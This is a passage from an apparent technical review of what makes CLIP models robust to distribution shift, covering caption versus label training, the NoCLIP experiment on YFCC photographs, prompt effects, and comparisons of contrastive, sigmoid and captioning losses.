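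Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, later re-tested three of these caption models. (The two teams overlap, as Vaishaal Shankar worked on both papers.) They measured ImageNet accuracies of 25% for the model trained on titles, 27% with descriptions added and 28% with tags as well. The last figure is lower than the original 31.5%, perhaps because of different prompts. They computed effective robustness from a trend line for the average of the five shifted sets:

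logit(average shifted accuracy) = 0.76 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 1.49

The line predicts 9.9% accuracy on the shifted sets for a model with 28% accuracy on ImageNet. The model trained on captions scored 10%, so its effective robustness was about zero.

### Borrowing OpenAI's text encoder

The experiment might have found no benefit from language because a text encoder trained on only 464,000 Flickr captions can't learn much about language. To check, Fang and colleagues loaded the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and again started the image encoder from random weights. In some runs they kept training the text encoder. In others they froze it, so the image encoder had to learn to match OpenAI's text embeddings.

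The model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained from scratch, 35.6% with a pretrained text encoder that could change during training, and 38.3% with that encoder frozen. The frozen version scored 30.2% on ImageNetV2, 15.5% on ImageNet-R, 5.0% on ImageNet-Sketch and 11.6% on ObjectNet. Interpolating between the label-trained models that used 40% and 60% of the images, at the same ImageNet accuracy, gives 30.9%, 15.3%, 6.2% and 9.9% on those sets. The average over the four sets is 15.6% for both the frozen version and the interpolation.

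This run is the most informative of the caption runs because its text embeddings do not come from a small data set. They had helped make OpenAI's own models robust, but an image encoder trained to match them on ImageNet's photographs gained accuracy and no effective robustness. A likely reason is that the text encoder can only supply a target. It can place "a sketch of a drake" near "a photo of a drake", but the image encoder has almost no sketches from which to learn which images belong there.

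Captions did change the image encoder in other ways. Crabbé and colleagues tested its final layer for 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours. They counted a concept as present if a single direction in that layer separated pictures with it from pictures without it, with an average precision of at least 0.9. The models trained on titles, or on titles and descriptions, had about as many concepts as some robust CLIP models. The model that also used tags had barely more than an ordinary supervised ResNet-50. Language supervision therefore seems to enrich what a model represents, but the number of concepts does not indicate robustness.

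Most of the robust CLIP models did differ from the others in having a few image-embedding components that were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for values that follow a normal distribution and much higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was about 3 for the ImageNet-Captions models and well above 3 for most robust ones. They suggest that training on larger and more varied data produces these extreme components, but they did not test this by changing the data.

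### Class names in place of captions

Fang and colleagues also trained CLIP models on the prompt templates that OpenAI uses for zero-shot classification, pairing each image with a text such as "A photo of a drake". These models still had a text encoder and a contrastive loss, but their text held no more information than the class labels. In another run, the researchers put the template in front of the Flickr caption. Runs marked "extra augmentation" in the table used random crops and mirror images of the photographs. The other runs cropped much more lightly.

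| Training text | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Template and caption | 34.7 | 27.1 | 10.5 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| Template only | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| Labels | 48.7 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Template only, extra augmentation | 59.0 | 47.6 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Labels, extra augmentation | 54.2 | 45.0 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.7 |

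Replacing the captions with templates that simply named the class raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points. With the templates, the contrastive loss did as well as cross-entropy, so the caption model's low accuracy was mostly due to its Flickr captions, where the text beyond the class name was mainly noise for this task.

The template models were less robust than the label models. With no extra augmentation, the template model was 1.8 points ahead on ImageNet but behind on all four shifted sets, by as much as 4.1 points on ImageNet-R. It trailed on ObjectNet too, so the advantage seen there with the Flickr text disappeared without it. Tags that name the setting of a photograph might help a model handle unfamiliar backgrounds, but none of these runs tested that.

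Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, used ImageNet-Captions to study a different kind of robustness, to training data in which some classes have many more images than others. They measured a model's bias towards common classes by how closely its accuracy on each class followed the number of training images in that class. They made the label training more like CLIP's than Fang and colleagues had, with the same light augmentation, normalised features and class weights, and a learned scale factor. Even CLIP models trained on templates were less biased than models trained on labels.

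The reason was the number of classes each image is compared with at each training step. A batch of 1,024 images from ImageNet-Captions contains only about 600 different classes, so the contrastive loss compares each image with only those classes, while cross-entropy always uses all 1,000. When Wen and colleagues trained the label model against a random selection of classes at each step, its bias fell to about that of the template model. Selecting about 100 classes worked best overall. An apparent benefit of CLIP's text was therefore a side effect of batch training that can be reproduced in label models. The same may not hold for sketches or odd viewpoints, which Wen and colleagues did not set out to test with these models.

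When Fang and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet, the effect of captions on accuracy disappeared. The ResNet-50 trained with templates reached 76.6%. When they added the recovered captions in several ways, such as appending them to the templates or matching each image with both texts, accuracy stayed between 76.0% and 76.9%.

### Objections to the inference

All of these models are weak. The best caption model built without OpenAI's text encoder or templates is right on fewer than one in three ImageNet images and fewer than one in thirty ImageNet-Sketch images. A benefit could be hard to see at this level, though other CLIP models with similar accuracy are clearly above the trend line. Crabbé and colleagues list a ResNet-50 trained by the CLIP method on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from outside ImageNet. It scores 32% on ImageNet and averages 18% on the five shifted sets, where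 their trend line predicts about 11%. The best of the ImageNet-Captions models scores 28% and averages 10%. If captions alone had produced a gain as large as the Flickr model's, it would have been visible in this experiment, but a gain of a point or two could be hidden by the scatter that the ResNet-18 illustrates.

In *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) warn that trends among weak models may not hold among accurate ones once the loss function changes, even on the same data. They added newly labelled Flickr images to 100 classes of ImageNet-Captions, for about 124,000 images in all, and trained a ResNet-50 once with captions and once with labels. Having fewer classes made the task easier, and accuracy rose to 57.4% with captions and 80.1% with labels. Average accuracy on four shifted test sets was 21.7% and 33.3%, respectively. The caption model therefore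 kept 38% of its accuracy under shift and the label model 42%, so this comparison shows no benefit from captions. But it is a poor test of robustness because the models' ordinary accuracy differs by 23 points, and Feuer and colleagues advise against comparing such ratios between models that differ so much.

They also tested what the extra words in a caption contribute by blanking out every word that was not part of a class name or the prompt. Accuracy on the 100 classes fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, but the proportion of accuracy kept under distribution shift barely changed, from 37.8% to 37.2%. The drop in accuracy seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose models did better with bare templates than with captions. The difference may be that a template always names the class, whereas a Flickr caption that doesn't mention the class has nothing left after the blanking.

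Besides their text and loss, the two arms of the main experiment differed in training length, optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. The label models trained for nearly three times as many epochs and used stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW. The difference in length may matter little, because Miller and colleagues found that the length of training mostly moves a model along the trend line. But extra augmentation raised the label model's ImageNet accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered its ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.8, so the training recipe alone can push a model off the line by more than the gap between captions and labels. The differences of 1 to 2 points in either direction are therefore not worth explaining. At this scale, the paired runs do rule out an effect close to the size of the one in OpenAI's models.

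A theoretical objection concerns what the captions say. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, dispute the conclusion that only the images matter. They consider photographs of cows that nearly always stand on grass. Grass looks much the same everywhere and cows vary a lot, so a classifier trained on labels learns to rely on the grass. For simple linear encoders and a simplified contrastive loss, they show that the similarity between an image and a text is approximately

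Σᵢ Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i in the image, bⱼ is the strength of feature j in the text, and Cᵢⱼ is the average product of the two features over the training pairs.

Suppose the "cow" feature averages +1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with variance σ², and the "grass" feature is +1 or −1 with almost no variance and nearly always agrees with the class in training. If the captions describe each animal fully, the weight on the cow feature is its average square, 1 + σ², and the weight on the grass feature is about 1. With σ = 1, the cow feature gets twice the weight of the grass feature. A cow on a beach then scores 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 in favour of "cow" on average, and given the variance, the model is right about 69% of the time. If the captions give only the class, the weight on the cow feature falls to 1, the two features cancel on average, and the model is right half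 the time.

Xue and colleagues also prove that captions containing only labels do not improve robustness, which agrees with the template results. Their theory predicts a gain only when captions describe the features that vary within a class. "Silent Rocker", the title of a rocking-chair photograph in ImageNet-Captions, does not describe such features. The failure of Flickr text to improve robustness is therefore compatible with the theory, and it leaves open whether better captions would help. Some later studies do find a benefit from captions, particularly descriptive ones. The theory assumes linear encoders and captions that report features accurately, and it cannot predict how large the benefit would be for a real network.

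The hardest objection to answer is the experiment's small scale. OpenAI's training set was more than 800 times as large as ImageNet-Captions, and its batches were 32 times as large. Loading OpenAI's text encoder makes up for the small amount of text, but nothing makes up for the small number of images or their lack of variety. ImageNet contains almost no drawings, so captions could not teach these models to connect a drawing of a duck with a photograph of one. Language might still help a model learn from more varied images, but that can't be tested with ImageNet's pictures alone. Fang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, taking more varied Flickr photographs and removing nearly all the language from training.

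## Flickr photographs without a language model

CLIP models trained on Flickr photographs do show effective robustness. In the opposite experiment, Fang and colleagues kept these photographs but removed the language model. If the robustness comes from the photographs, it should remain.

Fang, Wortsman and colleagues used YFCC-15M, a set of 14,829,396 Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. Radford and colleagues had selected it from a larger public collection, YFCC-100M, and OpenAI used it in training CLIP. The slides for the study, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, show the experiments as a grid, with ImageNet or YFCC photographs on one axis and training with or without language on the other. The empty cell was a model trained on YFCC without language.

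### Learning from the images alone

The photographs in YFCC-15M have no class labels, so an ordinary classifier can't train on them directly. Fang and colleagues began instead with SimCLR, a method that needs only images. SimCLR makes two altered copies of every image in a batch by cropping, mirroring, recolouring and blurring it at random. It then trains the encoder to recognise which copies came from the same image. For a copy i whose partner is copy p, the loss is

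ℓᵢ = −log( exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) )

where sᵢₖ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of copies i and k, and τ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss separates similar copies from dissimilar ones. The sum runs over every other copy in the batch. CLIP's loss has the same form, but CLIP matches an image to its caption, while SimCLR matches it to another version of itself. The encoder can learn that two crops of a duck belong together without any text containing the word "duck".

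Mu, Kirillov and colleagues (2021), in *SLIP*, had already trained a ViT-B/16 this way on YFCC-15M for 25 epochs, in batches of 4,096 images, so each copy had 8,191 possible partners. Fang and colleagues reused this encoder and compared it with a CLIP model of the same size that Mu and colleagues had trained on the same photographs for the same number of epochs.

With a linear probe fitted on ImageNet's labels, the two encoders reach similar accuracy on ImageNet, 64.0% for SimCLR and 66.5% for CLIP. SimCLR reaches 74.5% when it trains on ImageNet's own photographs, so training on Flickr pictures instead lowers its ImageNet accuracy.

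### Turning captions into labels

A SimCLR encoder does not connect images to class names, so it still needs some labelled examples. To get them, Fang and colleagues searched each image's title and description for the names of ImageNet classes and their synonyms. They kept an image only if its text matched exactly one class, which became its label. For example, a photograph of a ruined abbey whose caption mentions a church was labelled "church".

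This left 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of YFCC-15M, in 953 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Fang and colleagues call the set YFCC-15M-Cls. Its classes range in size from one image to 280,351, about a sixth of the set.

The 47 missing classes include sea lion, guinea pig, espresso machine and fountain pen, which people surely photograph. The matching rule probably excluded many of them. "Lion", "espresso" and "fountain" are also ImageNet classes, so a caption that mentions a sea lion matches two classes and the rule discards the image. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) reports a related problem, that strict matching tends to do worse as the list of search terms grows. It also tests an alternative that keeps the first match and ignores the rest.

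In the second stage, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the SimCLR encoder on these labels with cross-entropy. They made one pass through the data in batches of 64, sampled all classes equally often, and applied heavy random augmentation to the images. The resulting model, NoCLIP, has no text encoder, and the only information from text that it receives in either stage is a class number.

### Accuracy and robustness against CLIP

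The table compares this model with CLIP, in per cent. The last column gives the average that label models trained on ImageNet-Captions would have at the same ImageNet accuracy, interpolated from the results in the previous section.

| Training images | Method | ImageNet | Average under shift | ImageNet label models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC-15M | CLIP, with captions | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 |
| YFCC-15M | SimCLR, then labels | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 |
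| ImageNet-Captions | CLIP, with captions | 31.5 | 11.7 | 12.1 |

Both YFCC models are about 4.5 points above the ImageNet label models, while the CLIP model trained on ImageNet's photographs is slightly below them. Replacing the text encoder with a list of class names therefore lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.2 points but, judging by these averages, did not reduce effective robustness. The last column covers the four shifted sets other than ImageNet-A. If the YFCC averages include ImageNet-A, the figures to compare them with are nearer 13% and 12%, and the YFCC models' advantage is larger.

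Part of the small accuracy gap may come from the missing classes. They account for 4.7% of ImageNet's test images, and a classifier trained without examples of them will get nearly all of those images wrong. Its accuracy on the other 953 classes would then be about 37.5%.

The result also helps explain why OpenAI's linear probe lost most of CLIP's effective robustness. Like the probe, NoCLIP learns its class weights from labelled examples, but its examples are Flickr photographs, and it stays well above the trend line. A classifier can therefore stay robust without text. The photographs used in the last stage of training seem to matter more than the text does.

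Captions can give higher accuracy than CLIP's 37.9% from the same starting point. Mu and colleagues (who report 37.6% for that CLIP model) also loaded SimCLR weights into CLIP's image encoder and then trained it on the captions in the usual way. This model reached 41.1% on ImageNet, 5.4 points more than NoCLIP. The comparison is uneven, because this model trained on all the captions for 25 epochs, while NoCLIP made one pass over a ninth of the images. But it suggests that captions contain useful information that the class names miss, at least for accuracy. Mu and colleagues didn't measure this model on the shifted test sets.

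The YFCC models' distance above the line also depends on using ImageNet as the reference. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, used a similar caption search to build a labelled test set from YFCC. When they predicted shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy alone, 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC had an average effective robustness of 2.59 points. When they predicted it from accuracy on both test sets, the average fell to 0.77 points. ImageNet is unfamiliar to a YFCC model, so the model's shifted accuracy looks high by comparison. This changes what "robust" means here, but the explanation is still a difference in training images rather than language.

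### Why the recipe needs SimCLR and balanced classes

Fang and colleagues varied the steps one or two at a time. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Names searched for | Starting weights | Sampling of classes | Epochs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main name | Random | Balanced | 1 | 3.6 |
| Main name | Random | Balanced | 20 | 5.7 |
| Main name | SimCLR | Unbalanced | 1 | 15.0 |
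| Main name | SimCLR | Balanced | 1 | 32.1 |
| Main name | SimCLR | Balanced | 2 | 30.4 |
| Main name | SimCLR | Balanced | 5 | 27.1 |
| Main name and synonyms | SimCLR | Balanced | 1 | 34.5 |
| The same, with stronger augmentation | SimCLR | Balanced | 1 | 35.7 |

Without SimCLR, a network trained on the labels from random weights reaches only 3.6% accuracy after one epoch and 5.7% after twenty. Too few images can't be the whole problem, because YFCC-15M-Cls has more than ImageNet. But its labels are noisy, and its images are concentrated in the most common classes, leaving few for hundreds of others. Vision Transformers also need a lot of data. SimCLR learns without labels, so it can use all 14.8 million photographs, including the 88.6% for which the caption search found no usable label. The labels are then needed only to name distinctions the encoder can already make.

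Balancing the classes raises accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1%. With unbalanced sampling, one class can supply about a sixth of the training examples, and the classifier learns to favour it. This lowers accuracy on ImageNet's test set, which has the same number of images in every class.

Longer training lowers accuracy, probably because the network begins to fit the wrong labels. Fang and colleagues point to earlier work in which stopping early helped with noisy labels. Feuer and colleagues measured how much such noise can lower accuracy on their 100-class version of ImageNet. Labels from a caption search were 89% correct. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 80.1% with the true labels, even after the researchers had allowed for the smaller number of images.

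All these ablations concern ImageNet accuracy, so they show how Fang and colleagues got a classifier accurate enough to compare with CLIP, but not which step makes it robust. The version trained from random weights would best isolate the effect of the labelled photographs, but its accuracy is under 6%, too low for a sensible comparison of its effective robustness with CLIP's.

### The language that remains

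NoCLIP uses much less language than CLIP, but still uses some. Every label came from something a Flickr user wrote, and the captions also determined which 1.7 million photographs the second stage could use. Even the SimCLR stage depended partly on text, because Radford and colleagues had kept only photographs with English titles or descriptions. People who write proper captions may well take different pictures from those who leave the file name in place.

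A result from Mu and colleagues makes this last worry less serious. Their main method, SLIP, trains one image encoder on CLIP's loss and SimCLR's loss together. ImageNet accuracy was 42.8% when both losses used the same photographs, and 42.7% when the SimCLR loss used 15 million YFCC photographs from outside the captioned subset. The SimCLR loss doesn't seem to need photographs that passed the caption filter, although this test covered only ImageNet accuracy and the encoder still learned from captions.

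What Fang and colleagues did remove is nearly everything that one would ordinarily call language. NoCLIP never receives word order, grammar, or any word that isn't a class name. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Done Right for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, later took a middle course on a far larger scale. Their method, SuperClass, keeps every word of the caption but has no text encoder during pretraining. It splits the caption into tokens (words or pieces of words) and trains the image encoder to predict which of 49,152 possible tokens occur in it. Each token c has the weight

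w_c = log( |D| / (1 + df(c)) )

where |D| is the number of image-text pairs and df(c) is the number of captions that contain the token. A token found in one caption out of ten gets a weight of about 2.3, and one found in one out of 100,000 gets about 11.5, so rare and informative words count for more.

Huang and colleagues trained SuperClass, a ViT-L/16, on about 1.3 billion web image-text pairs. They then froze it and trained a text encoder to match its embeddings, which allowed zero-shot classification. The resulting classifier reached 79.7% on ImageNet, against 79.0% for a CLIP model they trained on the same data. SuperClass discards word order, so processing captions as sentences can't be essential for this level of accuracy. This comparison covers only ImageNet accuracy and doesn't show whether the two models would be equally robust.

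### The claim that language helps indirectly

Fang and colleagues conclude that language supervision affects robustness only indirectly. They reason that ordinary supervised training is expensive because people must label every image consistently from one fixed list, which pushes researchers towards narrower collections like ImageNet. Captions already exist for enormous numbers of web images, so a method that can learn from them can use a much more varied collection, and that variety produces the robustness.

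On this account, a sufficiently varied set of images with ordinary labels should work just as well. Andreassen and colleagues' BiT model, pretrained on labelled JFT images, is some evidence for that. NoCLIP is another example, and it took less labelling effort. Its labels for 1.7 million photographs came from their captions, so nobody had to look at the images, though some of the labels were wrong.

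The claim is plausible, but the YFCC experiment tests it with only one network, whose 35.7% accuracy is less than half that of OpenAI's best CLIP model. Feuer and colleagues, who trained ResNet-50 models on caption-derived labels without a SimCLR stage, got a less favourable result on YFCC. On the same 2.2 million photographs, the caption model scored 16.7% on ImageNet and averaged 10.8% under shift, while the label model scored 15.1% and 8.4%. The label model did worse under shift than the small difference in ImageNet accuracy would suggest, and label models were less robust on YFCC at every accuracy tested. On two other web collections, LAION-15M and CC-12M, label models were sometimes more robust. If captions had a strong direct effect on robustness, it should have appeared there too.

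## Changing the prompts and replacing the contrastive loss

CLIP also differs from an ordinary classifier because it takes its class weights from prompts and is trained with a contrastive loss. Fang and colleagues tested both differences as possible causes of its robustness. Their prompt results are fairly clear, but their test of the loss also changed the training data. Later studies that tried other objectives on the same web images and captions give better evidence about the loss.

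### Rewording the prompts

OpenAI gained nearly 5 points of ImageNet accuracy by choosing prompt templates well, and prompts could plausibly affect robustness too. OpenAI's 80 templates include "a sketch of a {label}" and "a tattoo of a {label}", which sound useful for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

Fang and colleagues kept a trained CLIP model's weights fixed and changed only the text. They used OpenAI's templates, the bare class names, or nonsense prompts that placed the class name somewhere among one to ten random words. The class names came from OpenAI's list, from WordNet (the lexical database that supplied ImageNet's categories), or from both. They also varied the number of templates from 1 to 80 and allowed up to four synonyms per class, such as "microwave" and "microwave oven".

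Across more than a hundred runs, the choice of prompt changed accuracy substantially. The only prompts that raised effective robustness also made the model much less accurate on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues suspected that the lower accuracy caused the gain, so they compared these results with those of a model whose answers they had deliberately corrupted.

### Why a worse model can look more robust

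Suppose a model scores 70% on ImageNet and 50% on a shifted test set, and lies exactly on a trend line with slope one on the logit scale. Its effective robustness is zero. If a random half of its answers are replaced with guesses among the 1,000 classes, which are right 0.1% of the time on either test set, it scores about 35% on ImageNet and 25% on the shifted set. The trend line predicts about 19% on the shifted set for a model with 35% on ImageNet, so the altered model seems to have gained 6 points of effective robustness, even though it has learned nothing about shifted images.

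The gain appears because guessing lowers both accuracies in the same proportion, so the spoiled model's accuracy on the shifted set stays at about 71% of its ImageNet accuracy. The trend line instead keeps the ratio of the odds constant. At accuracies of 70% on ImageNet and 50% on the shifted set, the odds of a correct answer are 2.33 and 1, so the shifted odds on the line are always 43% of the ImageNet odds. When accuracy is low, odds and accuracy are nearly equal, so the line predicts a shifted accuracy close to 43% of ImageNet accuracy, compared with the spoiled model's 71%. With only a quarter of the original answers left, the apparent gain is still about 4 points, and it shrinks to almost nothing as the model approaches pure guessing.

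Training on fewer images doesn't have this effect, because a model that has learned less makes its extra mistakes mainly on hard images, whereas random guessing causes mistakes on easy and hard images alike.

Replacing half of zero-shot CLIP's answers with guesses would raise its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 only from 5.9 points to about 6.9. This spurious gain is larger on harder test sets, where the trend line bends more.

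When Fang and colleagues mixed CLIP with a random classifier in varying proportions, the resulting curve matched the results for different prompts on most of the shifted data sets. The match is only approximate, because a bad prompt doesn't make CLIP guess at random. Still, it means that the higher effective robustness of some prompts isn't evidence that they help with shifted images. OpenAI's gain from writing class names for each data set came only from data sets whose categories fit ImageNet's badly.

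Every run still took its class weights from text, so the experiment tests only the effect of prompt wording. NoCLIP is better evidence on the effect of using text at all.

### Contrastive methods trained on ImageNet

If a contrastive loss makes models robust, it might do so without captions, so Fang and colleagues turned to models that learn from images alone. They evaluated models pretrained on ImageNet images with several methods, including SimCLRv2 (a later version of SimCLR), MoCo, SwAV and SimSiam. MoCo compares each image with a stored bank of earlier embeddings, and SwAV groups embeddings into clusters and compares the groupings. SimSiam pulls two views of the same image together without pushing different images apart, so it is contrastive only in a loose sense.

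These models had at most a little effective robustness on average over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The most robust image-only model was a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture and doesn't use a contrastive loss. It was still much less robust than CLIP, and Fang and colleagues leave open why it was more robust than the other image-only models.

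The result shows that a contrastive loss isn't enough to make a model robust when it is trained on ImageNet images. It doesn't show that CLIP's loss contributes nothing, because the models were also trained on different images from CLIP's and without captions. The loss might help only when the training images are varied enough.

NoCLIP also doesn't show whether the contrastive loss made CLIP robust, because its first stage used SimCLR, which has a contrastive loss too. Andreassen and colleagues' BiT model is better evidence, since it was as robust as CLIP on ImageNetV2 without a contrastive loss, but it was trained on different data, Google's JFT images. A clean test has to keep the web images and captions and change only the training objective.

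### A sigmoid in place of the softmax

The smallest such change keeps both of CLIP's encoders. In CLIP's loss, the texts in a batch compete for each image, and their probabilities add up to 100%. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced this competition with a separate yes-or-no decision about every pair. Their loss, SigLIP, is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( 1 + exp( −zᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ + b) ) )

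where N is the batch size, Sᵢⱼ is the scaled similarity of image i and text j as before, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch, and b is a learned offset. A batch of 32,768 pairs contains more than a billion mismatches, so b starts at −10, which makes the untrained model reject nearly every pair.

In the earlier example, the boxer photograph had scaled similarities of 28, 24 and 20 to the texts for boxer, beagle and Persian cat. With an invented offset of −25, SigLIP gives match probabilities of 95%, 27% and 0.7%. These don't have to add up to 100%, because SigLIP scores each text independently.

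Zhai and colleagues trained models with both losses on English image-text pairs from WebLI, a large web collection built at Google. With batches smaller than about 32,000 pairs, the sigmoid loss gave higher zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet than CLIP's loss. The sigmoid loss did best at about 32,000 pairs, while CLIP's loss peaked at 98,000 and still didn't surpass it. They compared ImageNet accuracy and the computing resources needed for training, but not accuracy on shifted images.

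In *SuperCLIP*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one ViT-B image encoder with CLIP's loss and another with the sigmoid loss. Each was trained on 512 million examples from DataComp, a public collection of web image-text pairs, in batches of about 16,000. The model trained with CLIP's loss scored 60.5% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, a shifted test set, and the one trained with the sigmoid loss scored 60.4% and 52.8%. Measured against the trend line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted, the two models have effective robustness of 5.4 and 5.3 points.

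Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, made the same swap when training on 10 million DataComp images. They connected each image encoder to a language model and tested each pair on questions about pictures from 20 benchmarks. The version with CLIP's loss scored 41.4% and the sigmoid version 40.8%. They didn't test the sigmoid version on shifted images.

### Predicting the words of the caption

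SuperClass, which predicts the tokens of a caption, departs further from CLIP, because its pretraining makes no comparison between different image-text pairs. The loss for one image is

ℓ = −Σ_c ŷ_c log( exp(x_c) / Σ_k exp(x_k) )

where x_c is the encoder's score for token c, and ŷ_c is that token's weight as a share of the total weight of the tokens in the caption. It is zero for tokens that the caption lacks. If a caption had just two tokens, with weights of 2.3 and 11.5, their targets would be 17% and 83%.

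Huang and colleagues also tried a loss that makes a separate yes-or-no decision for every token in the vocabulary. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 58.5% with that loss and 60.8% with the formula above. They suggest that the yes-or-no loss did worse because it treats a caption as a complete list of what is in the picture, when most captions leave things out.

Huang and colleagues then trained SuperClass and CLIP on the same data with the same batch size. After 128 million examples, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 51.2% for SuperClass and 48.8% for CLIP. After 1.28 billion examples, the figures were 73.6% and 71.4%. CLIP's loss is therefore not necessary for learning accurate image features, but they did not report accuracy on the five shifted sets.

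Zhao and colleagues, who share an author with SuperClass, added its word-prediction loss to CLIP's contrastive loss. They argue that a contrastive loss teaches a model only the distinctions that appear within a batch. In 10 million DataComp captions, "man" and "newspaper" occur together 333 times, but only 6 of these captions also say whether the man is real or a statue, so two such captions will almost never appear in the same batch. With the word-prediction loss, the model learns from each caption separately, and the loss adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

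The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent. The last column, in points, measures each model's ImageNetV2 accuracy against Andreassen and colleagues' trend line.

| Image encoder | Training examples | Loss | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 512 million | CLIP | 60.5 | 53.0 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B | 512 million | CLIP + words | 63.5 | 55.2 | 4.7 |
| ViT-B | 512 million | Sigmoid | 60.4 | 52.8 | 5.3 |
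| ViT-B | 512 million | Sigmoid + words | 64.1 | 55.9 | 4.8 |
| ViT-L | 512 million | CLIP | 66.1 | 57.4 | 4.2 |
| ViT-L | 512 million | CLIP + words | 70.1 | 62.5 | 5.1 |
| ViT-L | 12.8 billion | CLIP | 79.0 | 72.0 | 4.5 |
| ViT-L | 12.8 billion | CLIP + words | 80.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |

Adding the word loss raised ImageNet accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1 to 4 points. Effective robustness fell in three of them and rose in the other, never by more than about 0.9 points. All eight models are between 4 and 5.4 points above the line. These objectives seem to change how much a model learns from DataComp, but not how robust it is at a given accuracy. The evidence is limited to ImageNetV2, the mildest of the five shifts, so there could still be a benefit on drawings or unusual viewpoints.

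Changing the captions affected accuracy much more than changing the loss. Zhao and colleagues also trained ViT-B models on longer captions that a language model had written for the same kind of data. Average zero-shot accuracy over 38 data sets fell from 43.4% to 27.8% with CLIP's loss, and from 44.5% to 31.4% with the word loss added.

### Writing out the caption

OpenAI had abandoned caption writing as a training task because models trained that way learned to recognise ImageNet classes too slowly. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, closely matching the captioning and contrastive models in size and computing time. They trained both on the same billion English image-text pairs from WebLI, for up to nine billion examples. They didn't use a CLIP model to choose the pairs, so no contrastive model influenced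 the captioner through the data.

Their captioner has an image encoder and a decoder that writes the caption one token at a time, using the image and the tokens before it. Later tokens can therefore teach the image encoder little, because they can be easy to guess without the image, as "Tower" is after "the Eiffel". A variant called CapPa predicts all the tokens at once from the image alone on 75% of its training examples, which improved the image encoder on most tests.

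OpenAI's poor result may be partly due to its choice of network. OpenAI compared the two tasks with a ResNet-50, and Tschannen and colleagues found that captioning fell furthest behind in zero-shot accuracy with that network. The gap was smaller with Vision Transformers and narrowed as they got larger. When CapPa classified images by scoring each class name as a possible caption, the gap was 17.7 points for the smallest Vision Transformer and 7.4 for the largest.

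For the shifted test sets, Tschannen and colleagues froze the image encoders and fitted two classifiers, a linear probe and an attention probe, on ImageNet's labelled training images. The attention probe also learned which parts of the image representation to weight most heavily. The table compares CapPa with the contrastive model trained with the larger of the two batch sizes they tried. Figures are in per cent.

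| Encoder | Pretraining | Probe | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive | Linear | 80.2 | 69.2 | 73.2 | 40.3 | 51.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captioning | Linear | 78.3 | 66.5 | 67.7 | 22.1 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Contrastive | Attention | 82.6 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captioning | Attention | 82.0 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 50.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Contrastive | Linear | 84.2 | 75.0 | 83.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |
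| ViT-L/14 | Captioning | Linear | 83.0 | 73.1 | 81.1 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | Contrastive | Attention | 85.9 | 76.7 | 84.9 | 57.4 | 58.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | Captioning | Attention | 85.8 | 76.8 | 86.1 | 54.5 | 56.6 |

With a linear probe, the captioners look clearly less robust, trailing by about 18 points on ImageNet-A at both sizes. With an attention probe, most of this disadvantage disappears. The smaller captioner leads by 7 points on ImageNet-R and 4 points on ImageNet-A. The two larger models have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, and neither leads on all four shifted sets.

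Tschannen and colleagues suggest why the probe matters so much. The contrastive loss acts on a single pooled embedding through a linear layer, which encourages features that a linear classifier can separate. A captioning decoder reads the whole sequence of image features, so useful information can stay spread across the image, and a linear probe on the averaged features can't easily use it.

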